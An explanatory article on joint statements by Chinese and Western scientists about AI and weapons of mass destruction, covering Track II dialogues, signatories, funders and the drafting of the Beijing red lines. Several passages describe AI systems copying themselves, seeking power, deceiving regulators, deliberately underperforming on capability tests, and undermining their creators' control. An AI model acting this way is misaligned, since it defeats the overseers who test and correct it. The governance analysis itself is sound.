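# Joint Statements by Chinese and Western Scientists on AI and Weapons of Mass Destruction

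## Who takes part in these dialogues, and for whom do they speak?

Since October 2023, scientists and policy experts from China and the West have met outside official diplomacy to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and have published joint texts afterwards. A recurring concern is that an AI system could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological). In the best-known text, from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the signatories listed such help among their "red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show. More detailed proposals on AI and biology followed in 2025 and 2026. None of these texts binds a government, so their weight depends on who signed them and how free the signatories were to speak their minds.

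### Official and unofficial diplomacy

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track II (also written Track 2) brings together unofficial experts from different countries, and Track 1.5 mixes such experts with serving officials. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, uses the same definitions. Many of the unofficial experts are former officials. Beijing Review (2023), a Chinese state magazine, describes Track II participants as scholars and retired officials, and gives the example of a dialogue co-chaired by Tang Jiaxuan, a former state councillor, and Henry Kissinger.

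A serving official cannot easily think aloud in front of a rival government, because the other side may take any remark for a position or a concession. Unofficial participants can speak more freely. R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman explained that such talks explore ideas rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome and can use part of it or ignore it. Edelman added that people in government also lack the time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies.

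*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, published by the funder Founders Pledge, describes another use of these dialogues, the trial balloon. Officials ask an unofficial participant to suggest an idea, then raise it formally only if the other side responds well.

Official and unofficial dialogues can run in parallel. In May 2024 US and Chinese envoys held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva, and at about the same time experts from both countries met unofficially in Thailand. Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, interviewed one of these experts, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan wanted "open and candid discussions" that the two governments might not manage officially. The article, in the defence-technology outlet DefenseScoop, also described the people at these meetings as having "close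 government ties", so they may not be fully independent of their governments.

### How AI could help someone make a weapon

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, published the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, signed by scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. The signatories warn that an AI system might supply knowledge a would-be attacker lacks, help the attacker get past mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt, and help design a biological agent more dangerous than anything in nature. They expect this to let more people attempt a weapon and to let skilled attackers do more harm. They treated the design of whole viral genomes as a future prospect, but in August 2026 US researchers used AI to design new viruses, although only to combat bacteria, as Lewis (2026) reported in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*.

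It is harder to say how much better a person does with such a system than with other available means, a difference specialists call uplift. In early 2024, when models were far weaker than today's, The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* (2024) said that chatbots gave an unskilled person little more than the internet did. It expressed more concern about biological AI models, which developers train on data such as gene or protein sequences, and about similar tools in chemistry.

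Lewis, who thinks calls for an international agreement on the subject are out of touch with reality, makes a different objection: biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use, since they may well infect the attacker, and AI doesn't change that. The point has some force for governments, but less for a terrorist who does not expect to survive. Lewis also overstates the record by writing that such weapons have been used only in two small attacks. Japan used them against China in the Second World War, a history The Diplomat cites in arguing that Beijing has its own reasons to care.

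Two treaties already ban the weapons that these experts discuss most. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has one, run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has carried out hundreds of inspections in China. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for because so much of the equipment has harmless uses. According to Lewis, negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. Both treaties predate modern AI, and both bind states, which must in turn forbid the weapons to people under their jurisdiction. The dialogues, however, focus on non-state actors, terrorist groups or individuals who answer to no government.

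### The joint texts

Four of the main texts came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Three more texts concern AI applied to the life sciences (AIxBio). The first is the NTI statement already described. The second is *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) from INHR, which has offices in Geneva and a parent body in the United States. The third is the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) from NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a text on research priorities, under a steering committee with Chinese, Western and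 Singaporean members.

| Date | Text | Convener | Participants | Weapons or risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park statement | IDAIS | Scientists from China, North America, Britain and Europe | Advanced AI in general |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | IDAIS | Scientists, governance experts and Chinese company heads | All weapons of mass destruction, among other red lines |
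| September 2024 | Venice statement | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Scientists, with policymakers joining on the second day | The Beijing red lines, by reference |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement | Safe AI Forum, two Shanghai institutes | Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts | Deception and loss of control |
| December 2025 | Recommendations on AIxBio risks | INHR, with a US think tank | Fourteen endorsing organisations, four of them working in China | Mainly biological |
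| February 2026 | Joint statement on biosecurity | NTI and CACDA | US and Chinese experts; one officer of each body signed | Biological |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus | International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Chinese, Western and Singaporean scientists | AI safety research in general |
| Undated | Statement on biosecurity risks | AIxBio Global Forum, an NTI project | Individual experts, four of them from Chinese organisations | Biological |

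Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the Venice statement. Its signatories ask developers to show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set out in Beijing.

A few dozen people, many of whom now know one another, account for much of the agreement across the eight texts, so these are not eight independent groups reaching the same view. Yao signed the first three IDAIS statements and the NTI statement, attended the Shanghai meeting, and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio's record is nearly the same. Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University signed the NTI statement, and Zhang's centre endorsed the INHR recommendations. Jaime Yassif of NTI signed both of that body's texts.

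### The Chinese participants

Founders Pledge, which has funded several of these meetings, describes the supposedly non-governmental Chinese participants as close to the party-state and says they attend only with the Communist Party's permission. These ties vary considerably between organizations.

CACDA is nominally non-governmental but close to the foreign ministry. It works solely on arms control, which makes it a natural partner for NTI, and the two now meet regularly. After a first round in 2024, they held a two-day virtual meeting in January 2025, chaired by Yassif and CACDA's secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng. NTI's published agenda included oversight of risky research, screening of DNA orders, and safeguards for AI in biology. NTI reported that a meeting in Beijing in November 2025 produced the joint statement of February 2026.

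Tianjin University is a state university, and its Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy is the Chinese body with the most direct scientific standing on biological weapons. Its name is on a set of guidelines for codes of conduct for life scientists, which foreign academies of science have endorsed through their umbrella body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also published a text that endorses the guidelines and reaffirms the Biological Weapons Convention. Few other participants have had their work endorsed by a foreign ministry.

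The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) is a research institute that builds its own AI models. The Beijing city government and the science ministry helped set it up in 2018. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, its director, Wang Zhongyuan, and its founding chairman, Zhang HongJiang, all signed the Beijing statement. Their signatures mean something different from those of arms controllers, because a rule against dangerous capabilities would apply to institutes like theirs.

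Tsinghua University supplies more names than any other Chinese institution. Some, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, take part as computer scientists. Others come from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, which works on foreign policy and is Brookings's partner. The center's best-known figure is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, has written in favour of US–Chinese cooperation on what Xiao calls the existential risks of AI, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a US organisation that campaigns on the dangers of superhuman AI. It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to talk, so the selection is one-sided. But the memo also records that three IDAIS signatories are among the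 leaders of China's AI safety institute, an official body founded in 2025. They are Yao, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Concordia AI is the exception, a private organisation that works on AI safety from China and Singapore. Brian Tse represents it on the Singapore steering committee and in the AIxBio Global Forum, and Concordia endorsed the INHR recommendations. Much of what English-speaking readers know of the Chinese debate comes through its newsletter, AI Safety in China. One issue covered a November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese forum. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report. Unlike CACDA, Concordia has no ministry behind it, but it could hardly do this work in China against the government's wishes.

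### The Western conveners and their money

The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the IDAIS meetings. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. People from AI companies have nevertheless signed the statements. Sam Bowman of the US developer Anthropic signed in Venice, and the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at Bytedance, both Chinese developers, signed in Beijing. The executive director of Singapore's AI safety institute also signed in Beijing, and an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. With serving officials among the signatories, that meeting looks more like Track 1.5 than Track II.

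INHR runs its dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The dialogue mainly covers the safety of military AI, and its participants, who include retired generals and diplomats, come from thirteen countries, including Russia and India. It led to a working group on AI and biology in May 2024. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, paid for the dialogue. It also lists a grant of €115,000 for a session on AI and biology that INHR organised with CACDA, so CACDA has taken part in both of the main dialogues on biology.

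The same list includes $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* discloses earlier funding for that dialogue from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Berggruen was also a partner in the Venice meeting, where its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement. Sentinel Bio, which gives grants for biosecurity, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security are among the organisations that endorsed INHR's text.

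These are small sums by the standards of defence or diplomacy. Founders Pledge says a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. It defends spending some of that on business-class flights, good hotels and evening drinks, because organisers told its researcher that the frank conversations happen at the bar. The source of the money is more sensitive than the amount, because all the funders named here are Western or work mainly with Western donors, and Founders Pledge warns that a dialogue can look like a foreign influence operation. It would prefer funders from neutral countries, or several funders together.

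### Whether the participants are independent

Organisers and participants told Founders Pledge that Chinese delegates often read prepared statements in the official sessions and speak more candidly on the margins, so a formal session is a poor place to learn whether a Chinese scientist disagrees with Beijing's position on AI. One interviewee described some dialogues as "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Under those conditions, a joint statement may show only what the Chinese Communist Party was content to let its scientists sign.

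Some evidence against this objection suggests that Zeng and Yao speak from personal conviction. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and also a one-sentence warning about AI risk from the US Center for AI Safety. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. But the same evidence strengthens the second half of the objection, which concerns how participants are selected. Bengio and Russell were well known for their warnings about advanced AI before they convened the first IDAIS meeting, and the Chinese colleagues who joined them tend to share those fears. People who already worry about catastrophe will probably agree that it is possible, whatever their nationality. Founders Pledge concedes that dialogues in general risk raising one group of experts above the rest of their field. The IDAIS lists are therefore not a reliable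 sample of what AI researchers think in either country.

Defenders of the dialogues mostly accept the first charge but see it as an advantage. They argue that a Chinese expert with no line to the government could speak freely but would change nothing. Founders Pledge therefore advises against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymakers, and considers many meetings labelled Track II to be Track 1.5 in practice. Participants on both sides report back, and each side expects the other to do so. One participant in the talks on AI and biology told DefenseScoop that a Chinese report through intelligence channels would be welcome because the message would arrive faster.

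The best account of such a dialogue leading to a government decision comes from outside AI. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through Track II and Track 1.5 meetings. The concern then reached the Pentagon's leadership, which called its Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. This is one unnamed person's recollection, reported by an organisation that funds such meetings.

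The reply is a good defence of the dialogues as a channel, but the objection was about the joint texts as evidence. The closer the Chinese signatories are to the state, the better they serve as messengers, but the less they can tell anyone about independent scientific opinion in China. That may be acceptable when the question is what Beijing might tolerate. Edelman reports hearing real concern from Chinese interlocutors about terrorists using AI with biology, and if those interlocutors speak with the government in mind, the remark is more informative about policy. Two months later, Lewis wrote that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States at all. Neither account settles the matter, because Edelman has a stake in the dialogue and Lewis is judging from outside it.

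Access to officials also helps only if they are the right ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both capitals the people who know how to test AI models often lack authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate the models. A well-connected scientist may therefore be passing messages to an office that can do little with them. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* also warns that participants may spread know-how about building dangerous systems or accidentally disclose their own side's capabilities.

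Lewis also complains that letting non-governmental people into negotiations risks turning the negotiations into seminars. This objection concerns who should take part when states bargain. Track II participants do not bargain for anyone, so one could agree with Lewis entirely and still want such seminars held separately, before the negotiations.

### What a signature shows

The texts differ in whose names they carry. Individuals signed the IDAIS statements and the NTI statement on biosecurity risks. The NTI statement notes that affiliations are listed only for identification and do not imply institutional endorsement. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus also gave their views as individuals. So when Yao signs, neither Tsinghua nor the Chinese AI safety institute has agreed to anything. A signature shows that the expert was willing to endorse the text publicly. For a Chinese signatory, it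 also suggests that the authorities had no strong objection, though this inference could be wrong in any single case.

Members of INHR's working group took part as individuals, but organisations endorsed its recommendations, which is a stronger commitment than individual participation. The endorsers include the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres, which, according to INHR, also co-sponsored a presentation of the text at the United Nations in Geneva on 12 December 2025. INHR cautions, however, that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants, and CNAS, whose experts helped with the drafting, has a policy of not endorsing anything. The December 2025 version names fourteen endorsing organisations, including St Petersburg State University. Another version circulated by INHR names fifteen, leaving out the Russian university and adding Pour Demain, of Belgium and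 Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, of Hong Kong, so a reference to the endorsers is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

Only two people signed the joint statement of February 2026, Dai for CACDA and Yassif for NTI. They refer to "significant agreement" in the US–Chinese discussions on the nature of the risks, but the other experts who attended did not sign the statement. It therefore shows the position of two organisations, and CACDA is unlikely to have published a position on biological weapons that the Chinese foreign ministry disliked.

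The signatures on these texts do not show that any government agreed to them. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. This is the organisers' account of a private conversation, and it does not name the officials or record any commitment.

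## What did scientists agree in Beijing in 2024, and did later statements keep it?

Twenty-four scientists, policy experts and company heads agreed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. This was the second of five IDAIS meetings so far. Participants in Venice referred back to that rule later that year. In Shanghai in 2025, they turned to AI systems that deceive their makers. In London in April 2026, they wrote about biological attacks in some detail, but they treated them as a problem of testing and access and did not repeat the rule.

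### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The series began at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The governments met at Bletchley Park, which some accounts, including Noema's, mistakenly give as the site of the scientists' meeting. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the scientists' statement and the names of its 19 signatories. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is Russell's research group at Berkeley and was a partner in the event. Only four signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang.

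In half a sentence on weapons, the signatories wrote that frontier (the most capable) systems "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". They listed this among the near-term risks, alongside misinformation, and added that users could easily bypass the safety filters then in use.

The signatories also asked governments to define "clear red lines" but proposed none. They did specify the penalty: any system that crossed a line should be shut down immediately, along with every copy of it. It is hard to see how this would work for open-weight models, because the copies sit on computers the developer cannot reach. The signatories seem to have recognized this problem, since they wanted governments to register open-source copies and derivatives as well as the original models.

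The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English. In the Chinese, AI will pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, whereas in the English it "may pose" one. In the English, developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines, but in the Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. These differences may be only a translator's choices, and the sentence about terrorists is the same in both versions.

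### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel. The Beijing Academy of AI hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the US non-profit FAR.AI. The mix of nationalities had changed a good deal since Ditchley. In IDAIS's list, 13 of the 24 signatories have Chinese affiliations, ten have Western ones and one is from Singapore. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer based in Canada, signed for the first time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts British government officials among the signatories, but IDAIS's list contains none.

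Industry signatories were also new, and included Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and the chief executive of a smaller firm, RealAI. Concordia AI found Zhang's and Li's signatures notable because neither had previously expressed much concern about the risks of frontier AI. It also pointed out that the statement contains no binding requirements, so their companies had not committed to any safety measure. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI, did not sign, but he attended the meeting with officials and executives on the second day, according to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

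The often repeated report that Chinese officials were enthusiastic comes from that second day, when they were reacting to a text the participants had already finished. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed, found "remarkable agreement" on AI safety among those present, as Silicon UK reported. This is one participant's impression of a group that had come because they shared a worry.

The signatories agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

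- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- assist weapon development;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The scientists called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at future dialogues. The phrase "red lines" appears only in the English title. Concordia AI translates the Chinese title as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus".

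The red line on deception also matters for weapons. A regulator can find out what a system knows about pathogens only by testing it, and a system that deliberately did badly on the test would look safe. Under the Beijing text, such deception would be a breach even if the system never helped anyone build a weapon.

### The weapons line, word by word

Under the red line on weapons in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction ...". The statement contains no definitions, so the line's meaning depends on this wording alone.

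The red lines apply to AI systems, not to the people who use them. If a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent and it helps, the chatbot crosses the line, while the terrorist does not, though he may break many laws. Software cannot be held responsible, so someone else must be, and the signatories assign that responsibility to developers elsewhere in the text.

Three of the other lines forbid a capability. For instance, a system should not "be able to" copy itself without approval, whether or not it ever does. The weapons line instead forbids an effect, increasing what somebody else can do. A model that could give detailed information about dangerous viruses but reliably refuses to discuss them with strangers makes no attacker more capable, so on a literal reading it complies. If its developer then publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusals away, and the same model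 breaks the rule. The signatories may not have intended this distinction. The organisers' release describes the line as a ban on developing systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction", which is closer to a ban on the capability.

The release also uses "building" where the statement uses "design", and the two words mean very different things. An attacker who wants to use a known pathogen has little to design. Most of the work is obtaining, growing and spreading it, and an AI system that helped with all of this would arguably not have helped with design at all.

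"Substantially" has no baseline. The increase could be judged against what a person can do with a search engine, a textbook, a knowledgeable colleague or last year's AI model, and a system might pass one of these comparisons but fail another. Whether anyone can measure the increase is a separate and difficult question.

"Actors" includes governments, so on a strict reading, a model that helped a nuclear-armed state's own laboratories with a new warhead would break the rule. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of a nuclear power, is unlikely to have meant to agree to that. The earlier Ditchley text was clear that the worry was terrorists.

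The clause about treaties is the worst drafted part. It could mean that AI systems must not violate the conventions, but the conventions bind states, and software cannot breach a treaty. It could also mean that no system should increase the ability of *actors* to violate them. This makes better sense, although the comma makes it a less natural reading. But a terrorist group is not a party to either convention, so it can break only the national laws that put them into effect. Taken literally, then, the clause would cover help to a government and miss the people the scientists were most worried about. Silicon UK's report dropped the "or" and merged the clause with the rest, so that violating the conventions became one more thing a system should not be able to do.

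The meaning of the clause determines how much the line covers. The two conventions forbid producing and stockpiling weapons as well as developing them. The most sensible reading is probably that AI should not help anyone do what the conventions forbid. The line would then cover more than "design", at least for biological and chemical weapons.

The first half of the line covers nuclear and radiological weapons, since both are weapons of mass destruction, but the signatories named no nuclear treaty. The obvious candidate, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, allows five states, including China and the United States, to keep their nuclear arsenals, so it fits awkwardly with a flat prohibition. The text includes no explanation for the omission.

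A government that wanted to adopt the sentence would have to rewrite it first, but it would be unfair to hold a two-day meeting of mostly computer scientists to the standard of a treaty conference. The signatories knew the lines were unfinished and asked for methods to make them usable "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". A vaguer line is also easier to sign, and getting 13 Chinese signatories for any line on this subject was an achievement in March 2024.

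### How the signatories proposed to enforce the lines

The signatories first called on governments to immediately require domestic registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and stop dangerous models from spreading or running. The signatories didn't suggest numbers for the thresholds. The choice between capability and compute matters for weapons because many biological AI models are small compared with chatbots and would fall below a threshold based on compute alone.

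The boldest proposal would make access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether a country's domestic rules meet a global standard. The signatories did not say who would carry out the audit. Because it would examine a country's regulations, lax rules would penalise every developer there, including the careful ones. Civil aviation works a little like this. In an interview on 19 March, a week after signing, Xue Lan of Tsinghua suggested that states could agree global rules on a few "bottom lines", as they have for aviation safety, and leave the everyday risks of AI to each country. Xue also wanted to keep AI away from extremist organisations. But an aviation-style system needs countries with large markets to be willing to close them to those that fail the audit, and the two largest AI markets belong to the rivals whose compliance would be in question.

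Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, by "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A mathematical proof is at least conceivable for a rule about a system copying itself. It is much harder to imagine for the weapons line, because developers would have to prove how far a stranger with unknown skills and equipment could get with the system's help. That leaves evaluations, which can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe.

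Finally, the Beijing statement called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The figure came from Ditchley, and not all the signatories fully supported it. Later in March, at a roundtable in China, Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI backed a minimum of 10 or 15 per cent, claiming that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research costs on safety. Concordia AI noted that Zhang Ya-Qin had also publicly called for less than a third, but was encouraged that Chinese signatories would argue for a minimum at home, under their own names. That is a fair point, because signing a joint text is easier than repeating part of it to a domestic audience.

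The Beijing text dropped two demands from Ditchley. It does not require shutting down a system that crosses a line or specify any other response, and it does not mention open-source copies. In the same roundtable, Zhang HongJiang and Xue Lan both spoke in favour of open-source development. No public account of the drafting exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese side asked for the cuts.

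### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, produced a much longer text, mostly about the mechanisms that the Beijing statement had lacked. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) does not contain the word "weapon". It includes the weapons red line only by referring to red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". Six months after Beijing, the signatories therefore still used its red lines as examples but did not treat them as settled, adding that more scientific consensus on risks and red lines was still necessary.

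The main addition was what the signatories called a safety assurance framework. Experts first set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them must submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this. States could require independent experts to approve the case before training continues or the model goes on sale. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut the model down if it ran in conditions the safety case had not assumed.

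Setting an early warning before the red line addresses some of the objections to the Beijing wording. Suppose a regulator worried about biological weapons set the warning at the point where a model could correct a trained virologist's mistakes. A model that reached this point would not have crossed the line, but its developer would have to argue to the regulator that it could not. Nobody would need to know exactly where "substantially" begins, because scrutiny would start before then. The signatories did not work through this or any other example involving weapons, so the question of where to set the thresholds remained open. They also conceded that tests give only a coarse picture of a model and cannot guarantee that it is safe.

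They also proposed an international body that would bring together the national authorities responsible for AI safety and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions: registration of models, disclosure, and "tripwires", which set off a planned response. Over time, the body might set standards and use verification to enforce them. The statement again listed market access as a possible incentive, but left out the international audit included in the Beijing text.

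The third addition, verification, draws the most on arms control. The signatories wanted research into methods that would let a state check a developer's test results and confirm that promised safeguards were in place, without exposing the developer's secrets. Later, the same methods might let states check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The possible tools ranged from independent audits to mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories believed that trusted verification had enabled rival states to make agreements before and could do so again. A group of international funds would pay for the research, and these should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development, rather than the third demanded earlier.

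The signatories had changed too. They now included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy institute. Zhipu AI was represented again, this time by its chief scientist, Tang Jie, but nobody from ByteDance signed. The new statement's demands on governments were greater, and it was less specific about the harm to prevent.

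### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with deception. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the earlier statements had mostly described the dangers as future ones, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for safety assurance from developers, research on safe-by-design AI, and behavioural red lines that outsiders could verify.

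Weapons appear in neither Concordia AI's summary of the text nor the organisers' own. The new red lines were also poorly suited to weapons, because IDAIS describes them as lines around actions that AI must never take. An observer can in principle catch an AI system copying itself to another server. Explaining a step in a laboratory procedure, however, is something a system does thousands of times a day for students, and whether it has helped a terrorist depends on who asked. A behavioural rule about weapons assistance is possible, but the Beijing line would need substantial reworking because it is defined by the effect on someone else's ability.

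People close to the Shanghai dialogue were still working on AI's weapons risks at the time. The World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in the same city just after the dialogue ended. At a session there on development and safety, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state-affiliated research academy that advises on AI policy and standards, warned that advanced AI could assist the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two of Yu's colleagues had signed the Shanghai statement days earlier. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped to host the dialogue, presented a risk framework at the conference that it had written with Concordia AI. The framework includes red lines for biological and chemical risks, and the laboratory tested 18 models against its limits. The dialogue itself had a different agenda, and its statement reflected that agenda as well as the signatories'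 convictions.

Industry signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the US Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, also signed. Afterwards, the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as they had in Beijing.

### The Global Call and the Singapore Consensus

Many of the same people later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, including Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Bengio, Hinton and Russell. It was launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and has the support of more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations. Some signatories have closer knowledge of weapons or biology than most IDAIS participants, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty, and Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for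 a method of editing genes.

The signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They list "engineered pandemics" first among the risks that AI could escalate, but the call does not use the term "weapons of mass destruction" or propose any particular red line. In their answers to common questions, the campaigners say that they do not endorse specific red lines and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. They do offer examples, divided into uses of AI and behaviours of AI. Their nuclear example, under uses, is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which does not cover helping someone to make them. Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, a secondary account, lists systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction among the examples of forbidden behaviour.

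The Global Call had more than 300 signatories, but it asked for less on weapons than the Beijing statement, which had 24. The wider support still has value, particularly when it comes from companies. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement as an individual. By the time of the Global Call, his company, Zhipu AI, had renamed itself Z.ai, and it signed under its own name, as did the Beijing Academy of AI. An organization's signature is a stronger endorsement than an individual's, but a developer can more easily support red lines in general than accept a specific one that its next model might cross.

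The weapons question also competed for attention with newer worries. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argues for red lines with examples of fraud, the manipulation of children and models that resist shutdown. Participants at a roundtable in Athens in December 2025 tried to define which AI risks are unacceptable. The Future Society's report on the roundtable, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), devotes one of its seven thematic sections, among the shortest, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

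The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for research and prohibits nothing. The first edition followed a 2025 conference in Singapore and reflects the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The July 2026 edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has a chapter on assessing risk with a separate section on loss of control but none on weapons. Work on weapons would belong under the general headings of system evaluation and the analysis of effects on society. This is reasonable for a research agenda, because the same methods apply to many dangers. The agenda would be of little use to a government looking for agreed wording on weapons, but it might help a laboratory work out how to test whether a system crosses the Beijing line.

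### London, April 2026

The subject of weapons returned at the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. All four founders signed the resulting text, which Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) calls the London Declaration. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, published it in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

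The statement dealt with attacks by non-state actors using AI, first in cyberspace and then in biology. The signatories expected that within a year groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level means of cyberattack, and they thought some damage was now likely. They thought biology was following the same path more slowly, and that AI might soon give people very dangerous biological capabilities they lack today, possibly including the ability to design pathogens worse than any in nature. Unlike the earlier signatories at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, they named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility for coordination.

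For biology, they asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test frontier systems for "meaningful uplift for biological misuse for both experts and non-experts". This improves on the Beijing statement by specifying whose ability testers should examine. A system might help a professional virologist very little and a student a great deal, or the other way round, and these are different dangers. But "meaningful" is no better defined than "substantially" was, and the official Chinese translation, which uses a word closer to "substantive", doesn't make the threshold any clearer.

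A more important change is that the London signatories accepted that systems with dangerous biological capabilities would exist, whereas the Beijing statement said no AI system should have the forbidden effect. The London signatories wanted to limit such systems to "validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions" until other defences improved. They proposed graded oversight, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with authorities getting early access to the systems of most concern. For open-weight models, whose users nobody can vet, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data, while admitting that this would only slow the spread. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

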